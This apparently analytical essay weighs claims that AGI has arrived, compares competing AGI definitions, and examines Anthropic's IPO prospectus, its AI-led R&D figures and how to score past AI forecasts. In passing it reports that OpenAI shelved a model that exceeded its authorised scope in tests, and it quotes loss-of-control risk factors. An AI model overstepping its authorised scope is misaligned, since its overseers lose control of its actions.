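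That leaves a series of increasingly demanding tests. The easiest is ordinary conversation, and people in one experiment judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. Next comes expert work, such as winning Olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The hardest is revolutionary scientific discovery. According to the paper, current large language models (LLMs) pass the first two tests, and almost no human passes the third. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

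Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford reached the same conclusion in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a slow, unreliable computer from 1945 that could run any kind of program. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is, so an early chatbot counts as general even though it was often wrong, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

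Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen's group of changing the definition. In their view, AGI has always meant reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, which benchmarks don't show. They also argue that a model can give the same answer as a person for different reasons. In one study, people and models often agreed on how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models still gave confident ratings. This argument is strong because it predicts that models will fail when the right answer is "I can't tell". Their argument about mathematics is weaker. They treat AI solutions to Erdős problems mainly as fast recombination of known techniques, but that also describes a good deal of human mathematics, and a specialist had looked for the unit-distance disproof without finding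 it.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that Chen's group treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. The difference matters for forecasting because a model may be generally intelligent in the way an ordinary person is without being able to replace most workers, which is what many investors take AGI to mean.

### One model under eight definitions

OpenAI has also used a much looser definition than the one in its Charter: AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". According to The Next Web, Brockman relied on this wording. Rebecca Johnson asks which humans it refers to and what the systems are supposed to be smarter at.

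Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale for rating general AI systems in 2023. A system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. To earn a rating, it must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging and thought Competent came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

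In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than 30 co-authors, including Marcus, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and scored each out of ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't accept a long context window as a substitute for long-term memory, so a model that forgets each session can't score above 90%.

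*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser. In December 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

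The advisory firm Forrester published another definition of AGI, with four stages, in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declares that Astra has reached the first stage. That stage requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, which is a strange standard for general intelligence. Forrester also says AGI came a year earlier than anyone had thought remotely possible, although its own forecast for stage one was 2026 to 2030.

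The table applies each definition to Astra.

| Definition | What it requires | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Open-ended abilities, even if mediocre | Yes, like the chatbots of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | The breadth and depth of an individual person | Yes, like earlier models |
| Forrester, 2025 | Learning, collaboration and tool-building under supervision | Yes, barely |
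| DeepMind's Competent level, 2023 | The skill of a median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Unsettled |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Not shown |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Full marks on ten abilities | No, unless it can form lasting memories |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten tasks | No, one or two by Marcus's count |

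The philosopher David Chalmers tests disputes like this one by banning the disputed word and seeing what people still disagree about. Without the word "AGI", much of the disagreement between the top and the bottom of the table disappears. Agüera y Arcas doesn't say that Astra can win a Nobel prize, and Marcus doesn't deny that it will attempt almost anything a user types.

Forecasters still need to know how much paid work Astra can do without supervision, whether it remembers what it learns, and how far its abilities drop outside tests. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". One anecdote about an older model proves little about Astra, but a few thousand such records would be more useful to a forecaster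 than agreement on a definition.

Brockman's remark didn't change any answer in the table, but Astra may have changed two. Forrester counts Astra as the first model to meet its criteria. On launch day, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of his ten tasks, but he soon credited Astra with one or two.

### Did the critics move the bar?

Forrester accuses independent experts of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Its main example is Marcus, who helped write the 2025 definition but judged Astra by the ten tasks from his bet.

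Marcus and Brundage say that four of their tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. An AI that could do everything in the first two groups would score six but would still need two tasks from the last group to pass. It could therefore match a well-educated adult in every respect and still fail.

Marcus (2022) set a lower bar, offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that required AI to meet three of five conditions. Four of those conditions reappear among the ten tasks in the 2024 bet. The fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, does not because the 2024 bet excluded robotics. If the one or two tasks Marcus now credits Astra with are among those four, Astra is one or two short of his 2022 standard and six or seven short of his 2024 standard.

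But Marcus raised the bar 20 months before Astra, together with Brundage, an optimist who had just left OpenAI, and he hasn't raised it since. They agreed that eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, but that doesn't make the bet a definition of AGI or imply that seven would be strong evidence against it. Marcus goes too far if he uses a low count to show that Astra isn't AGI.

Definitions have drifted in both directions. Musser describes how researchers used to move the boundary between human and machine intelligence after each advance, from chess to Go to chatbots, so that machines never crossed it. Now developers are trying to erase it. Goertzel and his colleagues never meant AGI to require superhuman ability, and they considered the human level an arbitrary point that machines would pass.

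### "Sparks of AGI" and GPT-5

Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper said that the early version of GPT-4 its team had tested could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete form of AGI. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the team, later joined OpenAI and took part in the Erdős episode.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" relied mostly on striking examples. GPT-4 wrote code that drew a recognisable unicorn, and it explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The paper also reported that GPT-4 planned badly and couldn't learn from experience. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were using the research-paper format for publicity. Gary Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't examine the model or its training data.

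The critics were right about the method, because outside researchers couldn't rerun the tests on the same version of GPT-4. Bubeck later said that GPT-4's drawings of unicorns got worse as OpenAI trained the model for safety. The model's score of 27% also suggests that "incomplete" was an understatement. But the paper has proved a better guide to where such models were heading than the view that they were a dead end, since GPT-5 had doubled that score two and a half years later.

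OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman didn't call it AGI. He said that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic, but admitted that it couldn't keep learning after release, an ability he considered important. When CNBC asked him about AGI in the days after the launch, he called it "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super* (2025).

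Marcus headlined his review of GPT-5 "Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Programmers argued about the review on a forum. One had found the expensive Pro version far better than two rival models, and suspected that the standard GPT-5 was mainly a way for OpenAI to cut costs. If so, many people judged the technology by a product built to save OpenAI money.

Hendrycks and his co-authors published their scores two months later. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but much lower scores elsewhere, so Altman was roughly right about some topics but wrong to say "any". The zero for long-term memory matched the weakness he had admitted. But the disappointing launch was poor evidence that progress had stalled, because AI improved substantially over the next 13 months.

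### Strategy or honest disagreement

Some scholars think vague terms are useful because they are vague. Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, argued in 1984 that leaders often state goals loosely so that people who disagree can all support them, a practice he called strategic ambiguity. Voices of VR quotes a history of AI in the 1950s that lists "fluid definitions of key terms" among the ways its founders sought legitimacy. In the theory of deep hype, Belsunces Gonçalves makes a similar point about investors.

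All of this fits what happened in September, but so does ordinary disagreement about a difficult concept. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that only one of them predicts.

People who simply disagree about what counts as human-level AI would each keep the same definition whoever is asking, while strategic speakers would loosen theirs when they want credit and avoid the subject when asked for proof. Huang behaved much like a strategic speaker. He used a billion-dollar app as his standard in March, called the milestone senseless in August and gave no standard in September. Brockman's case is less clear. He put himself at "70 to 80% there" in the spring and said he had arrived by September, and a better model could explain the change. But OpenAI's Charter had a demanding definition, and he apparently used a looser one.

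Altman has criticized the term AGI as imprecise, but he has also used it to make a confident claim about what OpenAI can build. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that he called it "a very sloppy term" in January 2025, and he was still complaining about the word 20 months later. Yet around the time the January interview appeared, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

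Money may explain what Huang posted and when, but it doesn't explain why anyone believes that AGI is here. If claims of AGI were only a sales technique, the people with the most to gain should make the strongest ones. Huang and Lochmiller fit that pattern, but the professors in San Diego had no chips or data centres to sell, and they made a stronger claim than Brockman did seven months later.

The deep hype theory is weakest at explaining the declarations themselves, because it concerns promises too distant to check, and a customer can test a claim that AGI has arrived the week it is made. Defenders of the theory could reply that the promise has moved to superintelligence. Altman said on the podcast that OpenAI's staff talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. This supports the theory only a little, since Goertzel's circle expected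 machines to pass the human level long before the idea could make anyone rich.

Critics also have reputations to protect, so the same tests apply to them. Hanna and Bender introduce their podcast as a search for the worst AI hype, which they then "pop", so they would find it awkward to conclude that a claim was sound. Marcus has spent years explaining the limits of language models. If he were only defending that position, we would expect him to dismiss Astra or invent a new requirement. Instead he praised it and began to count tasks in its favour. The praise partly suited him, because he thought Astra built symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. But conceding one or two of the ten tasks did nothing for his reputation as a sceptic and brought him slightly closer to losing his bet.

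Marcus bet $2,000 for charity and Brundage bet $20,000, but both have promised to donate regardless of the outcome, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity.

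## Statements that are costly to make

The charity bet between Marcus and Brundage is weak evidence of how strongly either man believes his side, because neither has much to lose. A chief executive who tells a podcast that AGI is near risks even less. Some statements do expose a developer to a loss, and they deserve more weight if the developer would be hurt more by making them falsely than by making them truthfully.

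The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but Spence assumed that able people find a degree easier to get. If a degree is worth the effort only for able applicants, it can identify them even if it teaches nothing useful.

Suppose a developer gains $100 million if customers believe that its model cuts their costs, and it considers promising refunds to customers whose costs don't fall. Refunds would cost it $20 million if the claim is true and $150 million if it is false. Only a developer with a true claim would make the promise, so customers can believe a claim that comes with one. If refunds on a false claim cost only $60 million, developers would promise them whether or not the claim was true, and customers would learn nothing from the promise. A $50 million advertising campaign wouldn't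 help customers identify true claims either, because it costs the same whether the claim is true or false.

How well a legal penalty deters lying depends on the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it. A 5% chance of a $1 billion judgment costs a liar $50 million on average, which isn't enough to deter a lie worth $100 million.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June and made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The table compares the prospectus with what the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have told the general public.

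| Subject | Essays and public remarks | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in Anthropic's work | Engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025 | Models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research |
| AI that builds its successor | "We are not there yet", and it isn't inevitable | A central part of the business plan |
| Danger | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
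| Loss of control | Within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |

The left column draws on Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, and on Amodei's remarks in the press. The quotations on the right come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The interpretation of the business plan comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", its phrase for models that build and train their successors. The June essay put the date "20XX?" beside that phrase.

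The facts are the same in both versions, but the numbers and dates are in the essays and remarks. Reporters found the prospectus alarming, while Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger a good deal. Both reactions make sense, since the reporters were comparing it with other companies' filings and he with what Anthropic usually says.

The difference in tone has a legal explanation. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

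Section 11 lets buyers recover only for a fall below the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. If a false statement caused the shares to fall to $63, Anthropic would face claims of up to $22.5 billion on the 1,127 million shares sold. Stating an opinion is also safer than stating a fact. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company hides facts that undercut it.

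American law usually protects companies that make predictions. A 1995 statute created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, or that investors can't prove the speaker knew to be false. The statute excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public, though courts may still excuse a forecast surrounded by specific warnings under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Once Anthropic is an established public company, the safe harbour will usually cover its forecasts, so a prediction about 2029 will carry less legal risk for Amodei on an earnings call than it did in the prospectus.

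The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, has punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, had failed to disclose that most orders needed human help. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contractors were doing much of the work by hand. These cases all concerned what a product did at the time. They should make a developer careful about saying that Claude writes most of its code, but they do little to deter it from forecasting AGI.

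### The incentive to over-warn

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing, or 28%, to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX gave 38 pages out of more than 250. A company can be sued if it leaves out a risk and the harm occurs, but it loses almost nothing by warning of a harm that never comes. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. By Spence's reasoning, the warnings do little to show that Anthropic's models are dangerous, because a developer with harmless models could print the same warnings just as easily.

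A company can face legal risk if it warns that a harm might occur when it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims against Facebook for describing misuse of user data this way, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place. Forecasters therefore have reason to check whether a warning changes from "may" to "have" between drafts.

Anthropic made a change of that kind. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. In an earlier amendment to the prospectus, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current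 models. Because the determination is partly a forecast, made without the safe harbour, it is good evidence of what Anthropic's management expects but weaker evidence that the doubling has happened.

Anthropic priced the offering eight days later, on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which doesn't mean it vouched for the truth of the prospectus. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, then fell to $88.65 the next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut*. The offering raised a record $93.5 billion, and a private sale of shares to buyers including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and AMD raised about $26 billion more.

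NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026) reports that the shares briefly fell to the $83 offering price on 20 November and were up about 4% in premarket trading on Monday 23 November. The fall is weak evidence of whether investors believed the prospectus, because technology shares were falling generally. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), investors had begun to doubt that AI spending would pay off soon enough, but still valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the past year.

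### The 26% figure

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Five days later it launched Claude Opus 5.5 and reported in the system card that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the share of work Claude leads and the second is about the speed of progress.

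Let f be the share of the work that Claude leads, s how many times faster that work goes than before, and h how many times faster the rest goes with AI's help. If the tasks follow one another, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / [f/s + (1 − f)/h].

With f = 0.26, suppose Claude does its share instantly and doesn't help with the rest, so that h = 1. The speed-up is then 1/0.74, or 1.35. For a speed-up of 2, the work that people lead would also have to go 1.48 times as fast (h = 1.48). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the Opus 5.5 card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. In this formula, a speed-up of 1.5 requires h to be only 1.11.

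The formula may overstate the speed-up. Some of the work Claude leads, such as extra tests, might not have been done otherwise. Research can also stall while people wait for experiments to finish running. The word "sustained" also matters, because Claude led almost nothing in February, so even a doubling in August would have been recent.

Courts trust admissions against interest because people seldom invent facts that hurt them. The system card's denial that progress has doubled deserves less weight than such an admission, because Anthropic may also have benefited from it. Investors would rather hear that progress has doubled, but the doubling is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and a company with a model to launch has a reason to stay below it.

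Outside evidence suggests that Anthropic erred on the low side. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. The main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

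METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. The central estimate put the pace at 1.9 times the old rate. If AI accounted for between half and all of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate. These figures are averages over a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the pace at the end of the year may well have been higher.

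Anthropic's staff thought the effect was much larger. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They may have been right about their own tasks, but a forecaster who took 12 as the speed-up in AI progress would have overestimated it by a factor of six.

Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its finding more persuasive. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted a lot of it, including material on what might slow progress down. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others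 how to go faster.

Anthropic released another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with a system card dated 9 November, the day before the company told investors that it had met the threshold. In the card, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

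### "Too dangerous to release"

Some critics regard warnings of danger as advertising, because a model that could bring down a power grid can presumably also do routine office work. A Constellation Research analyst called Anthropic's essays "marketing gold" in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Boston 25 News describes AI's combination of enormous risk and potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

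A developer loses little by issuing a warning. It loses more by withholding a model, but only if it could have sold the model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and held back the full version because it feared misuse such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so it lost almost nothing by waiting, and the attention may have helped because it was about to look for outside money. The episode is good evidence that a developer can raise an alarm too early, sincerely or not, but forecasters can infer little from it about companies with billions of dollars in sales.

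In April 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their systems first. The UK AI Security Institute tested it and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* the same month. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

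The institute's result counters the charge that Anthropic made up the capability, but it doesn't settle why Anthropic held the model back. The company lists a shortage of computing power among its risks, and a developer that can't serve everyone gives up fewer sales by serving only a few customers. Exclusive access may also have made the model more desirable. About two months later, Anthropic launched the Fable version with more safeguards, so the restriction delayed sales more than it reduced them. Anthropic's reasons matter little for a forecast of hacking ability, because the evidence for that ability comes from the test.

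The third case is harder to explain as advertising. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that is too good at hacking may impress customers, but they don't want to buy an assistant that exceeds its instructions. The decision also left the market to a rival. Mowshowitz considers Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI releases version 6.2.

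OpenAI could have used safety as an excuse for shelving a model that was disappointing in other ways. Outside tests of GPT-6.1 would help to settle whether it did. Without such tests, the shelving is evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling the model, but forecasters can infer almost nothing from it about whether the model was more capable than Astra.

### What spending reveals

Investment is the costliest statement a developer makes. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the forecasting inputs with a real predictive signal, because it reflects informed bets by people with "skin in the game". That is a fair reason to give a company's spending more weight than its slogans, but it doesn't establish what the company is betting on.

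The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and that it couldn't cancel most of the contracts. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Sales at that rate would cover the payments but leave little for staff and other costs. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion, or $80 billion to $114 billion a year over the same period. Sales would have to grow by as much as 70% to cover that, and they grew by 45% in that quarter alone. The contracts therefore show that Anthropic expects lasting demand for its models, and they would make sense even if AGI were decades away.

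Rivalry weakens the inference further. Suppose a developer can spend $100 billion on data centres, and that doing so would bring in $500 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. With no rivals, it should invest if it thinks the chance of AGI is above 20%, because 0.20 × $500 billion = $100 billion. Now suppose that a rival is building anyway, and that a developer which holds back will lose $60 billion of its existing business whether AGI comes or not. The investment then pays if

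p × 500 + 60 > 100,

which means at any probability p above 8%. If the loss to the rival were more than $100 billion, the developer should invest even if it were certain that AGI wouldn't come. Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals unless it closes the loop suggests that this motive is a strong one.

Speakers also don't bear all the risk themselves, because outside shareholders take much of the loss if demand is lower than expected. Google and Microsoft, which bought Anthropic shares in the private sale, have the same conflict of interest as Nvidia has with OpenAI, because Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $31 billion on Microsoft's.

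### "Could" and "will"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan and summarised them on its blog. Forum users noticed that the wording of its forecast differed between the two. Anthropic wrote in the submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in the blog post it expected that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI" it meant, among other things, systems that match or exceed Nobel prize winners in most fields.

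Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of powerful AI by 2027 can honestly write "could emerge as soon as". "Will emerge" suggests a probability well above 50%, and the blog also dropped most of 2027 from the window. Amodei had used a third version in February: "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This is closer to the submission than to the blog, and it gives forecasters a latest date they can test.

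Anthropic used stronger wording in the blog post than in its government submission, so the difference is poor evidence that it exaggerates to governments. A company trying to frighten officials into action would have put the stronger wording in the submission. Whoever shortened the document for the blog may have dropped the qualifiers, as people do when they summarise. But many more people read blog posts than government submissions, and anyone who read only the blog would have thought Anthropic much more certain than it was in the submission. When a developer gives the same prediction in several forms, a forecaster should record all of them and use the most carefully drafted one to judge the company's confidence.

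## The record of leaders' dated predictions

People can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when they have its most careful wording and the deadline has passed. They still argue, for example, about whether Amodei's best-known prediction failed, and how badly. Forecasters could avoid many of these arguments by agreeing on the scoring rules before looking at the outcome.

### How to score a prediction

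A usable record contains the speaker's exact words, the date, the deadline, any hedges and the meaning of the key terms. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The deadline was 31 December 2025, and "probably" suggests a chance above 50%. Musk didn't define "smarter", so the scorer has to define it. The blogger jessicata, who collects and scores AI predictions each year, judged this one mostly false but found it hard to weigh AI's uneven abilities.

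A prediction is *met* if the event happens by the deadline and *late* if it happens afterwards. It has *failed* if the deadline has passed without the event, and it is *open* until the deadline arrives. A failed prediction can still become a late one, so the size of the error matters too:

slippage ratio = time the event took ÷ time the speaker gave

A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as the speaker said. When a speaker gives a range, it is fair to use the later end. If the event hasn't happened yet, the time elapsed gives a minimum ratio.

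Open predictions can distort a record in either direction. AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger of AI forecasts, bases its hit rates on resolved predictions only. Suppose a company leader makes ten predictions for 2030, and two have come true by 2026. The other eight can't fail until 2030, so the leader's hit rate is 100%. A sceptic who says that ten things won't happen before 2030 has the opposite problem, because any of those predictions can fail early but none can succeed until the deadline. Until then, the sceptic's hit rate can only be zero. Counting each prediction only when its deadline arrives treats both fairly.

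Generous verdicts can also distort a record. The same ledger confirmed a prediction that big technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. It based that verdict mainly on the combined cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which includes sales of ordinary storage and computing.

The choice of predictions can matter even more than the verdicts on them. If 12 of a leader's 20 predictions came true, a critic could quote five failures and a publicist five successes. The newsletter Cold Takes reported on a wide search for systematic records of past futurists, which found mainly that their records are hard to judge. jessicata's list is a convenience sample, and she warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect fast progress.

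### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were among the founders of AI research. In a 1957 lecture, printed the following year and quoted at length by Conversable Economist (2020), Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
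- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Deep Blue beat Kasparov almost 40 years after Simon's lecture, for a slippage ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) of about 4. The score for the theorem prediction depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, for a ratio of 3.9. By a stricter standard, the prediction might not have come true until the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, for a ratio of 6.9. The music prediction was vague from the start, since Simon told the same audience that a computer in Illinois was already composing pieces that a "competent judge" found aesthetically interesting.

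In an email exchange the year after Deep Blue's victory (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment was too generous about the dates, but anyone who concluded in 1967 that computers would never beat the best human chess players made a worse mistake than he did.

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this line to 1965, but Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is bigger in other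 jobs. Simon's claim should therefore be taken literally, and it had failed by 1980. Sixty-six years after he made it, the slippage ratio is at least 3.3, unless current AI can already do any work that a person can.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997. The prediction failed unless AGI is already here, as Chen and his colleagues believe, in which case it could count as late, with a ratio of about 2.

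In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied saying it and later said the reporter had made it up. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation may not belong in lists of failed predictions, since Minsky may never have said it.

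The British mathematician I. J. Good left a better record to study because he kept revising his date. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive improvement in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

None of these men had an AI product to launch, though researchers did need grants. Their errors were at least as large as those of today's executives, so people can make predictions that are too early without a commercial motive.

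### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The predictions of a few famous people are too small a sample to judge how well researchers in general have predicted AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the speaker gave a range.

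The best-known finding is that many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 it labelled "non-expert" (39%). Critics of the field offer the cynical explanation that twenty years is close enough to make someone's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will hold the prediction against them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the speaker's expected lifespan.

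The cluster of predictions at "twenty years" is weak evidence of evasion. People like round numbers, and someone who thinks AI is possible but not close might honestly say "twenty years". The same person repeating that answer for two decades would be stronger evidence, but the database contains little information about repeated predictions.

The paper's other main finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The paper had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

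Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, sorted the predictions by the speaker's field, and the groups looked quite different. The first two columns of figures come from Armstrong's reanalysis, which Grace published. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. It covers predictions made since 2000 and gives the median year by which each group's members thought human-level AI more likely than not.

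| Group | 10–25 years away | Over 75 years away | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

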